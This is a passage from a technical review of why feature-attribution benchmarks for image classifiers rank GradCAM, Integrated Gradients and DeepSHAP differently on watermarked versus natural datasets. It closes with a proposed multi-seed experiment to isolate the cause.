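However, Kim and colleagues had to change the network and the amount of training data along with the rule. Their main network for the simple rules had three convolutional layers, and the one for the complex rules had four larger ones, because smaller networks couldn't learn those rules accurately enough. Most complex rules also needed 15,000 training images per combination instead of 2,000. The larger network is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the drop also appeared when they repeated the experiments with two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG-16.

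Part of the drop may come from the answer key. Under the rule described above, a picture with the large box and the letter B but no small box is labeled negative because the large box is present and the small one is absent, but the key lists only the large box as relevant. Thirteen of the fifteen method variants had their lowest average score on this combination, and most of them put more attribution on the letter than on the box.

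A method could reasonably give the letter some credit, because the letter B alone makes a picture positive and adding the large box makes it negative. Suppose the network outputs 1 for the letter alone, −1 for the box alone, −1 for both, and 0 for an empty picture. The letter's Shapley value is then ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, and the box's is ½ × (−1 − 2) = −1.5. A method that calculated these values exactly would put 0.5/2 = 25% of its absolute attribution on the letter and score 75%. All the methods scored below 50%, so the key can explain some of their shortfall but probably not all of it.

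The number of objects in the picture also mattered. Even when the rule depended on a single object, adding irrelevant ones drew attribution away from it. A network can therefore get a better score on a picture with fewer objects, even though it follows the same rule.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a method's score on their simple pictures is roughly an upper limit on how well it would do in more realistic settings. Even if this holds for every method, it doesn't predict how the methods would rank on photographs, because one may fall further below its limit than another.

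SMERF supports the general claim that the task affects attribution quality, but it doesn't reproduce Li and colleagues' reversal. Integrated Gradients did better than GradCAM under both simple and complex rules, although simpler rules helped GradCAM more. The complex rules differ from ordinary object recognition because they require a network to combine several objects, whereas either the fin or the head may be enough to recognize a dolphin.

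### Separating the task from the pictures

Li and colleagues base their explanation on the similar ROAD curves for the two sets of numbered images and on the higher accuracy of the networks that read numbers. High accuracy after random relabelling shows that the network uses the number. That this explains GradCAM's fall is an inference, because adding the numbers changed both the task and the pictures that ROAD repaired.

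Stamping a random number on every photograph while keeping the original labels could help show whether GradCAM fell in the ranking because the task changed or because the pictures contained numbers. The pictures would look like Li and colleagues' watermarked ones, but the numbers would carry no information about the class, so the network would have to recognise the objects. If GradCAM ranked first again, the numbers alone could not explain its fall, and the change of task would be a much more likely cause. If it still ranked below other methods, the numbers could be affecting the maps or the ROAD test even when they are unrelated to the label.

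Even if GradCAM returned to first place, two explanations for its earlier drop would still be possible. The number is a simpler clue than the object, but it is also small, sharp-edged and confined to a compact rectangle, which alone could make a coarse map like GradCAM's score poorly.

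## How the inserted feature's size, shape and brightness favour some methods

The size of a mark can decide which attribution method gets the higher Attr%, even if the methods stay the same. In a constructed example, the image is a single row of 16 pixels. A coarse method divides the row into four cells of four pixels and spreads its attribution evenly over every cell that contains a relevant pixel. A fine method puts 60% of its attribution on the relevant pixels and spreads the other 40% evenly over the whole row.

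| Relevant pixels | Coarse method's Attr% | Fine method's Attr% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 62.5% |
| Two in the same cell | 50% | 65% |
| Three in the same cell | 75% | 67.5% |
| Eight that fill two cells | 100% | 80% |
| Eight in a row that overlap three cells | 67% | 80% |

When only one pixel is relevant, the coarse method highlights four pixels, so three of them don't count. The fine method scores 60% plus a sixteenth of the remaining 40%. The coarse method scores higher when three pixels are relevant, but position matters as well as size. If eight relevant pixels start in the middle of a cell, the coarse method has to highlight twelve, and it again scores lower than the fine method.

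ROAD would score these maps differently because it uses only the order of the pixels. With one relevant pixel, ROAD removes that pixel first under the fine map. The coarse map ties it with three others, so ROAD removes it after 2.5 steps on average. With eight relevant pixels that fill two cells, both maps rank all eight ahead of the rest, so ROAD can't distinguish the maps. In this example, a larger mark therefore removes the coarse method's disadvantage under ROAD but doesn't put it ahead. Cell size could help explain GradCAM's loss on Li and colleagues' numbers, but not its win on ordinary photographs.

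### Coarse maps on small and large targets

People normally apply GradCAM to a network's last convolutional layer. For pictures 224 pixels wide, Domeniconi and colleagues give that layer's usual resolution as 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Suppose a map highlights every cell that a square mark touches and nothing else. The table shows the highest Attr% that map could get with the mark in the most favourable position.

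| Grid | Width of a cell | Mark 10 pixels wide | Mark 60 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 32 pixels | 10% | 88% |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 39% | 88% |
| 56 by 56 | 4 pixels | 69% | 100% |

Real GradCAM maps would usually do worse, because enlarging them to full size blurs the edges of the cells. Still, GradCAM could look precise on a benchmark with large marks and poor on one with small marks.

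Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but their maps are noisier and distinguish less well between classes. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes in their *Where's Waldo?* dataset to challenge blob-like maps. The dataset would suit a test of whether GradCAM drops in the ranking, but they used it to compare scores such as ROAD with the answer key and published no ranking of attribution methods on it. They also did not include plain GradCAM among the ten methods they ran, and they took the maps for methods related to GradCAM from an early layer.

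The evidence is better for large targets. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for one class fell on that class's photograph. Each target was a quarter of the picture, so a coarse map could easily fit inside it. GradCAM did well, while Integrated Gradients did little better than chance.

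Most of that gap disappeared when Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It then did about as well as GradCAM. When they kept it at the pixels but blurred its maps with a window 257 pixels wide, it beat GradCAM on VGG-19. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, so they more often did well on the same pictures.

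Blurring can raise a map's score because it lets positive and negative attributions cancel. Suppose four pixels in the right photograph get 3, −1, 3 and −1, and four in another photograph get 2, −2, 2 and −2. The right photograph has 6 of the 10 units of positive attribution, or 60%. If we average neighbouring pairs, its pixels all get 1 and the other photograph's all get 0, so its share rises to 100%. The original attributions already summed to 4 in the right photograph and 0 in the other, but the score counted the positive part of the noise as a mistake.

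This is close to the smoothing experiment missing from Li and colleagues' comparison, although Rao and colleagues scored location rather than the effect of removing pixels. It suggests that GradCAM's lead on large natural objects may be due more to resolution than to how well it reads the network.

A second test reversed the result. Rao and colleagues processed each photograph in the grid separately and gave each its own output, so that the other photographs could not affect it. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Integrated Gradients was now almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. GradCAM averages its gradients over all positions, so it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, even though only one could have influenced the output. The trained weights were the same in both tests, but the first test mostly penalised noise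 and the second penalised confusion between similar objects. Each method is prone to only one of these errors.

### Marks that match the baseline image

Integrated Gradients has a different weakness, which depends on colour. Consider another constructed example, a network with a single input pixel whose output is

$$f(x) = 1 - x$$

where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network detects darkness, so a black watermark pixel gives the highest possible output. The gradient is −1 everywhere, and the attribution of the black pixel is $(0 - x') \times (-1) = x'$, which is simply the brightness of the baseline.

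| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| White (1) | 0 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is near zero, and here that check would rule out a black baseline. The check is less helpful for a network that classifies white numbers on black rectangles. An entirely black picture contains no number, so it may well pass, but every black pixel in the rectangle will then get zero attribution. Some of those pixels matter, because a 3 differs from an 8 only where strokes are missing.

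*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates two factors in Integrated Gradients. One of them, the distance from the baseline, doesn't depend on the network. With a black baseline, this distance is largest for white pixels, so white numbers and stripes start with an advantage over most of the surrounding photograph.

The effect also occurs in ordinary photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts get no attribution with a black baseline. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because melanomas are often dark, so the lesion would get almost no attribution.

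On a blank canvas, the choice of baseline alone can determine the score. If the canvas and the baseline are both black, only the white strokes of the number differ from the baseline. Every other pixel gets zero attribution, so Attr% is 100% for any network that produces a nonzero map, even one with random weights. If the canvas were white and the baseline still black, a score of 100% would not be guaranteed.

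However, a baseline of 0 isn't always black. Zhou and colleagues, like many others, subtract the average colour of ImageNet from their pictures before they train a network. After this step, 0 is a medium shade, and black pixels have values well below it. Li and colleagues report a baseline of 0 for their ImageNet runs, but readers can't tell from that number alone which colour the method cannot detect.

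Other baselines have different biases. A blurred copy of the picture is a popular choice, but a pixel that looks like its neighbours barely changes when blurred, so it gets little attribution. A narrow blur would leave the middle of a white stripe 32 pixels high unchanged, so the method could find only the stripe's edges. The same method would find most of a number written in thin digits, because blurring changes them almost everywhere. A baseline of random noise avoids this bias. Some of its pixels will match the picture by chance, but averaging over many noise images reduces that error.

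Integrated Gradients can have problems even when the colour is well chosen. Sarpong and Commey point out that the path from a zero baseline begins outside the range of the training data, where training hasn't constrained the gradients. In a watermark benchmark, the network has seen only full-strength marks, but Integrated Gradients collects gradients from faded ones.

### Reference images that contain the mark

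DeepSHAP can give a watermark too little credit if its reference images have the same watermark. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, illustrate this dependence on the reference with a network that predicts mortality. When they compare a 67-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex account for much of his high predicted risk, but neither matters when they explain the same prediction by comparing him with other men over 60.

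Suppose a watermark adds 1 to the logit, a share $q$ of the reference images have the same mark in the same place, and the rest of the image gets 0.25 in total absolute attribution. In a marked image, the mark differs only from the unmarked references, so its average attribution is $1 - q$. In an unmarked image, the same spot gets $-q$.

| References with the mark | Attr% for a marked picture | Attr% for an unmarked picture |
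|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% |
| Half | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% | 78% |

The references therefore determine whether the method detects the presence of a mark or its absence. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found that most methods detected present watermarks better than missing ones. Their version of SHAP used the whole test set as references, and about half of those images had a watermark. But the watermarks varied in position within a rectangle and had random digits, so at any given pixel most references had no mark, which is close to the case in the first row of the table. This can't be the full explanation, because methods without references had the same difficulty.

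When stamped numbers mark 100 classes, the references carry different numbers from the picture. If the rectangle is always in the same place, a picture stamped 40 and a reference stamped 48 have the same first digit, so the 4 gets no credit from that comparison. This is a reasonable answer to why the network predicted 40 rather than 48, but not a full account of the evidence it used. According to the documentation of SHAP, a software library that includes DeepSHAP, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its average output for the references. Evidence that the picture shares with all its references therefore gets no credit.

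This complicates comparisons between datasets. Someone who runs DeepSHAP on CIFAR-100 with ordinary reference images, then on watermarked photographs with watermarked ones, has changed the attribution method's settings along with the data. A single zero reference, which Li and colleagues used on ImageNet, avoids this but, as with Integrated Gradients, pixels that match the reference colour get no attribution.

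### Fainter marks and busier backgrounds

Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether methods find conspicuous marks more easily. They trained 100 networks in groups of five. Within each group, the type of edit and the region it could affect stayed the same, but the edit became easier to see. Watermark letters, for example, grew from 7 to 15 pixels. The labels were again random, so Attr% should have been close to 100% at every size.

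SHAP's Attr% on watermarks rose with the size of the letters, so benchmark designers can improve its score by choosing a larger font. No other combination of method and edit showed a consistent rise. Zhou and colleagues note that people need attribution methods most for artefacts that are hard to see, so a method that does well on large watermarks may fail where it would be most useful.

The background can matter too. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) placed identical artificial lesions on Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that looks like clouds, and on slices from MRI scans of the brain. Images in one class had no lesions, and images in the other had two soft-edged dark spots, each 10 pixels across. The noise images had the outline of a brain, to keep the two datasets as similar as possible.

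Budding and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and kept the best. Average accuracy was 98% on the noise and 94% on the scans. They compared eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions. The plain gradient did fairly well on both backgrounds. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. One version of it did well on the scans but less well on the noise. PatternNet, which replaces the network's weights with patterns estimated from data, did better on the noise.

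Some of the maps, including PatternNet's, mostly reproduced the background. Others showed lesions in healthy images, mainly on the scans. So the ranking depended on the background even though the lesions and the labelling rule were the same. But each dataset needed its own networks, and those trained on scans were less accurate and varied more between runs, so some of the change in ranking could come from the networks.

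Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they removed the photographs behind their numbers. This may be because the numbers had the same contrast on every background, whereas the lesions darkened whatever was underneath, so the same lesion could be obvious on one background and faint on another. Budding and colleagues also tested none of the attribution methods that Li and colleagues used, which were GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP.

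### Watermarks that predict nothing

Clark and colleagues, whose attribution maps highlighted even meaningless watermarks, varied what a watermark meant to the network while its appearance stayed the same.

Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and a watermark consisting of a pale translucent logo with text. In the informative setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had it, so its presence was unrelated to the animal. In the third setting, no training image had it. They trained 25 networks for each setting, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

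They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random picture of one class a higher score for that class than it gives a random picture of the other. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
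| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Absent | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row used the watermark, because their test scores fell by 13 percentage points when it stopped predicting the animal. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three tests. If attribution maps reflect what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more credit in the first group than in the second.

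Clark and colleagues measured this credit as the average attribution of a watermark pixel divided by the average for the whole picture:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of watermark pixels. This ratio is Attr% divided by the watermark's share of the picture, about 12%. A map unrelated to the watermark's position scores about 1, and a score of 2 corresponds to an Attr% of about 24%.

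They scored five methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which passes signals backwards through the network and keeps only the positive ones. For comparison, they also scored a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. The filter never sees the network. These are the average scores for cats with the watermark:

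| Method | Informative | Balanced | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On the same cat images without the watermark, the five methods scored between 0.99 and 1.24. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the scores (measured by $R^2$). Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3%. Every method correctly assigned slightly more importance to informative watermarks, but the difference would be very hard to notice in a single map. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

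Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mainly on how salient a structure is, and hardly on what the model learned. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because a mark that was absent from training can still affect a network's output. For networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the test pictures had them (bottom row of the AUROC table). Those networks did react to the watermarks, so a faithful attribution map should assign the mark some importance. The balanced networks may also have used the marked pixels as suppressors.

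The score also uses absolute values, so it ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative. An informative watermark should consistently push the output towards "dog", while a meaningless one might push it either way. The watermark in the informative setting was also only a partial clue, since the animals were still visible and one in five dogs lacked it. If the labels were randomly reassigned, the mark would be the only evidence, and the gap between informative and meaningless marks might be larger.

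### Edges or brightness

The pale watermark was bright and had sharp edges. Clark and colleagues separated these two properties by reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did about as well as before. The edge filter's absolute values didn't change.

Results for three of the five methods changed sharply. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the informative and balanced networks, but showed no clear shift for those trained without watermarks. This fits the $1 - x$ example, because with the pixel values reversed, a zero baseline is white and a pale mark is close to it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, so they probably respond more to edges.

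A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures, which adds no local edges. Clark and colleagues used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, described by hue, lightness and saturation. In one setting they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the class. But for every method except Deconvolution, the share of attribution on lightness depended mainly on the test picture's brightness, whatever the network had learned, and was larger for brighter pictures.

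These results are a problem for watermark benchmarks because the mark is often the brightest or sharpest thing in the picture, so a method that responds to edges scores well on the same pictures as one that tracks the network. In a white stroke one pixel wide on black, the edge filter gives each stroke pixel an absolute value of 2, because two of its neighbours are white and two are black. A pixel in a smooth part of a photograph gets only 0.2 if it is 0.05 brighter than all four neighbours. A blank canvas has no other edges, so nearly all of the filter's output falls on the rectangle or right beside it. Its Attr% would be close to 100%, even though the filter doesn't use the network.

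An easy way to check a benchmark is to run an edge filter alongside the attribution methods. If the filter scores as well as the best of them, the benchmark doesn't show whether the methods reflect the network's behaviour or just the image. As a more thorough remedy, Clark and colleagues recommend designing informative features that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings.

Benchmark designers could also add a decoy. Zhou and colleagues suggest inserting features unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, and checking that they get little attribution. If the inserted feature is a number, designers could stamp two on each photograph, with the left one giving the label and the right one chosen at random. The two look alike, so an edge filter would divide its output about equally between them. A method that tracks the network should give more attribution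 to the left number, and the difference in Attr% between the two would be a better score than Attr% for the left one alone.

Clark and colleagues used one network design and each method's default settings, and did not test GradCAM or DeepSHAP. With a zero reference, DeepSHAP multiplies by the distance from the baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, so it probably depends on brightness in a similar way. GradCAM's formula contains feature maps but no pixel values. Its maps may still respond to edges, but the choice of baseline colour can't affect them. The white numbers in Li and colleagues' comparison could therefore have favoured Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP over GradCAM. Rerunning Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on the same networks with a white baseline would test this. If GradCAM still came last, brightness would not be the reason.

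## Telling a real change of ranking from ordinary variation

Attribution methods can rank differently on two collections of ordinary photographs, or on two networks trained on the same collection. If this happens often, GradCAM's fall in the ranking between CIFAR-100 and its watermarked copy may be ordinary variation, which wouldn't need an explanation based on the task, the score or the mark's colour.

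### How rankings differ between natural datasets

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared fourteen methods on eight unedited datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes) contain small grey images. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) contain small colour images. ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365 contain larger photographs. The researchers scored each method on 256 correctly classified images per dataset, using more than a dozen metrics, most of which remove or insert pixels. They also tested whether each method beat a map of random values.

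On both CIFAR datasets, the methods formed two groups. GradCAM and KernelSHAP, which hides patches of the image to estimate their Shapley values, did better on some metrics. DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients with many baselines, did better on others. The same split appeared on all three sets of larger photographs. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that it arises because some methods produce coarse maps and others produce fine ones. Whether GradCAM beats DeepSHAP therefore depends on the metric, even within a single dataset such as CIFAR-100.

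The results on SVHN were different, although the network had the same design as for CIFAR. DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients beat the random map on every metric. Nobody had edited or relabelled these photographs, but the task was to read digits, as it was for Li and colleagues' numbered images. Fine maps may therefore do well on digits in general, but this is only weak evidence, because Gevaert and colleagues did not compare GradCAM directly with the other methods on SVHN.

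They did compare DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT this way. DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80% of ImageNet pictures under most metrics, the two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT scored better on most MNIST pictures under almost all metrics. The ranking therefore reversed between two natural datasets, though each dataset also had its own network design.

The order of the methods also varied from picture to picture. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ between the rankings with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

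$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Most metrics had fairly low alpha values. One method can still be reliably better on average when alpha is low, but many pictures are needed to show it.

Easier tasks seem to give steadier rankings. In Gevaert and colleagues' results, most metrics were most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a score like Attr%. With a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 when the classes were cars and cats and 0.71 on ImageNet. With a small VGG network, alpha was below 0.6 throughout. If this pattern holds for ROAD, the ranking should be steadier on numbers, which the network classified with over 99% accuracy, than on the original CIFAR-100.

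### How little three methods can show

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. With three methods, the formula simplifies to $1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_i d_i^2$. If the order on one dataset is A, B, C, there are only six possible orders on another:

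| Order on the other dataset | Sum of squared differences | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 8 | −1 |

A single swap of neighbours halves the correlation. Two random orders agree completely one time in six, and are exact opposites just as often.

In Li and colleagues' comparison of three methods, GradCAM went from first to last. The rank correlation is therefore −0.5 or −1, depending on how the other two methods rank. If the second order were random, GradCAM would come last one time in three. It came last on both sets of numbered images, which would happen one time in nine if the orders on those sets were random and independent.

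These figures treat rankings as random draws, which real rankings are not, and they ignore how far apart the methods were. The gap on the numbered images was large, so a chance result is less plausible there. But the order of three methods can't establish much by itself, because even a complete reversal would occur by chance one time in six, too often to pass the usual 5% threshold. The chance falls to one in 24 with four methods and one in 40,320 with eight.

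### Larger comparisons disagree about stability

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods in a benchmark called Meta-Rank, which covers six network architectures and four natural datasets (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet). They did not pair every architecture with every dataset. Using two removal orders, most or least important pixels first, they produced 26 rankings in total.

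One study measured how well the rankings agreed across three of its architectures and three of its datasets. The correlation between rankings exceeded 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons where only the architecture changed, and in 5 of 18 where only the dataset changed. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, was among the better methods for a VGG-19 on ImageNet but third from last for a VGG-19 on a food dataset.

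The 0.8 threshold is strict. Two random orders of eight methods reach a correlation of 0.65 less than 5% of the time, so many correlations below 0.8 could still reflect real agreement. Even so, in these results, switching from one natural dataset to another often changes the ranking to a similar degree, so it is hard to treat a changed ranking on watermarked photographs as remarkable in itself.

The problem persisted with ROAD. Duan and colleagues used it to rank eight methods on a ResNet-18 for satellite images and an Inception-v4 for food images, with both removal orders. None of the correlations between the four rankings was above 0.8. Architecture and dataset changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The eight methods did not include plain GradCAM or DeepSHAP.

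*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a still larger benchmark, tested 17 methods with 20 metrics and found that rankings typically carry over well between datasets and architectures when the data are of a similar kind. It probably found more stable rankings than Duan and colleagues did partly because it averaged each method's rank over many metrics, which smooths out disagreements, while they compared rankings under one score at a time. Li and colleagues also used a single score, so Meta-Rank is the better guide to how much their ranking might vary.

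Klein and colleagues also name GradCAM and related methods as an exception, because their ranks differed more between architectures. Differences between architectures can't explain the reversal Li and colleagues found, since they used VGG-16 throughout, but the reversal might not occur with another architecture.

The results for ROAD alone give some support to GradCAM's lead on photographs. When Klein and colleagues combined three image datasets and three architectures, GradCAM and two related methods ranked third to fifth out of 17, DeepSHAP ninth and Integrated Gradients twelfth. The rest of the top six were methods based on the attention weights of Transformer networks, which also highlight regions rather than single pixels. This fits the suspicion that ROAD gives smooth maps higher scores. But coarseness can't fully explain the ranking, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored blocks of 16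 by 16 pixels and came only tenth and eleventh.

On three-dimensional medical scans, GradCAM fell to fifteenth under ROAD, behind Integrated Gradients (ninth) and DeepSHAP (tenth). So GradCAM also lost its lead over both methods on data that nobody had stamped or relabelled. Klein and colleagues attribute the weakness of methods like GradCAM on scans to blockier maps. But they also had to fill the removed parts of the scans with random noise instead of averages of neighbouring values, so the way the score was calculated changed along with the data and the networks.

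### Synthetic shapes and two kinds of medical scan

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) scored four methods on drawn shapes, three-dimensional shapes, MRI scans of brain tumours and CT scans of chests. Its results let us compare the change in ranking from synthetic to real data with the change between two real datasets. One method, Guided GradCAM, multiplies a GradCAM map by a finer map from Guided Backpropagation. The scores measure how well each map matches the marked object or diseased area. The table ranks the methods by their average on four of these scores, first using the full maps and then using only the top 10% of each map.

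| Dataset | Full maps | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, gradient | Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, gradient |
| 3D shapes | Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, gradient | GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, gradient |
| Brain MRI | Guided GradCAM, GradCAM, gradient, Integrated Gradients | GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
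| Chest CT | gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided GradCAM, GradCAM | gradient, Guided GradCAM, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients |

With full maps, the two synthetic datasets give the same order, and each has a correlation of −0.4 with either medical dataset. But the correlation between the two medical datasets is even lower (−0.6), so these results don't show that synthetic images produce a ranking of their own. With only the top 10%, the 3D shapes agree better with the brain scans (0.8) than with the 2D shapes (0.4).

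These figures measure overlap rather than faithfulness, and each dataset had its own network design. They still show why a comparison of synthetic and real images needs a second real dataset. Without one, any difference between the two datasets can look like a general difference between synthetic and real images.

### Two networks trained on the same images

Meta-Rank's most stable rankings came from a single training run. Duan and colleagues ranked the methods for a ResNet-18 on satellite images after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data and got almost the same order each time, so the exact stopping point matters little. This doesn't show whether the order would hold after retraining from different random weights, because each network was trained further from the one before.

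Training the same architecture again can change the maps. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained networks with the same architecture. Changing the architecture may matter more. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), GradCAM maps agreed only moderately between architectures, and much less than between networks of the same architecture. Neither result shows how often retraining would reorder the methods, because every map could change without changing the order of the average scores.

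A ranking can change when only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, changes. This has been found in benchmarks that rank variants of sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated training with three seeds, and only 9 of 34 metrics ranked the same variant first all three times. Attribution methods may be more or less stable than this, but a ranking from one seed needs checking.

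### A comparison that could isolate the cause

The next experiment should keep as much as possible the same. All networks should share one architecture, and each attribution method should keep the same baseline and layer throughout. The scoring method should also stay fixed, including how it fills in removed pixels, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings from tests that delete or insert pixels are highly sensitive to that choice.

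It would be better to track the gap between two methods than their order. Let $A_{\mathrm{IG}}$ be the network's accuracy after ROAD removes the top 20% of pixels according to Integrated Gradients, and $A_{\mathrm{GC}}$ the accuracy when GradCAM chooses the pixels. The gap is

$$g = A_{\mathrm{IG}} - A_{\mathrm{GC}}$$

Lower accuracy is better in this test, so $g$ is positive when GradCAM performs better. Researchers would train five networks on the original photographs and five on the watermarked ones, each with a different seed, and calculate $g$ for each network.

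If watermarking made no difference, every division of the ten gaps into two groups of five would be equally likely. There are 252 divisions, so the probability that all five gaps on the original photographs would exceed all five on the watermarked ones is 1/252, or 0.4%. With one network for each dataset, the corresponding probability is one half. Scoring more images doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the same two networks more precisely without showing how other networks would differ.

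A clear result would still show only that these two datasets differ. To find out whether the difference is unusual, the researchers would need five more networks trained on a second natural dataset, such as Caltech-256 at the same image size. SVHN would be a useful third natural dataset because it involves reading digits in unedited photographs. If GradCAM also ranked lower on SVHN, reading digits could cause the drop without any relabelling.

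The researchers could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the picture by keeping the watermark fixed and lowering $r$ in steps, following Zhou and colleagues' relabelling procedure. On CIFAR-100, $r$ could be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. If changed labels are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, the photograph carries no information about the label at $r = 0.01$. The number always gives the new label, so every step uses the same kind of picture and only how well the object predicts the label changes.

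At $r = 1$, however, the network may already ignore the object, in which case lowering $r$ would change nothing. If the researchers swapped the numbers between test pictures and found that the network ignores the object, they would need to add networks trained with random numbers and the original labels.

A separate series would keep $r$ at 0.01 and change the mark, for example to a number twice as large and to Li and colleagues' wide stripes.

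The comparison also needs dummy methods that don't use the network. An edge filter would stand in for fine maps, and a smooth blob in the middle of every picture for coarse ones. If the blob beats Integrated Gradients on ordinary photographs, GradCAM's lead there is no evidence of faithfulness. In the series with a fixed watermark, the blob's map stays the same at every value of $r$. If its score worsens along with GradCAM's as $r$ falls, the cause may be that the evidence has moved from the middle of the picture to the watermark.

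Clark and colleagues set a good example by stating in advance what each explanation predicted. If networks used uninformative watermarks to clean up other pixels, for instance, the marks should have received more credit after training with such marks than after training without any. If novelty mattered most, only networks that had never seen a watermark should have given it much credit. The same can be done here:

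| Explanation for GradCAM's fall | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Variation between training runs | The gap changes sign between seeds on the same dataset |
| Ordinary differences between datasets | The gap differs as much between two natural datasets as between original and watermarked photographs |
| The change of task | The gap shrinks and reverses as $r$ falls, while the dummies' scores barely change |
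| The mark's size or shape | The gap depends on the mark at fixed $r$, and GradCAM recovers on large marks |
| A bias in the score | The smooth dummy beats Integrated Gradients on photographs, or the dummies change places when GradCAM does |

More than one of these could be true. The size of each change in $g$ would show how much each cause contributes, which a list of ranks can't do.

The design needs about 50 networks: 15 for the three natural datasets, 25 for the five values of $r$ and 10 for the two extra marks. This is manageable, since Clark and colleagues trained 75 for their watermark study. A laboratory that can train only some of them should start with the extra seeds on CIFAR-100 and the second natural dataset, because the other series are worth running only if the reversal is larger than the variation among those networks.

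## Ranking methods on the original data and model

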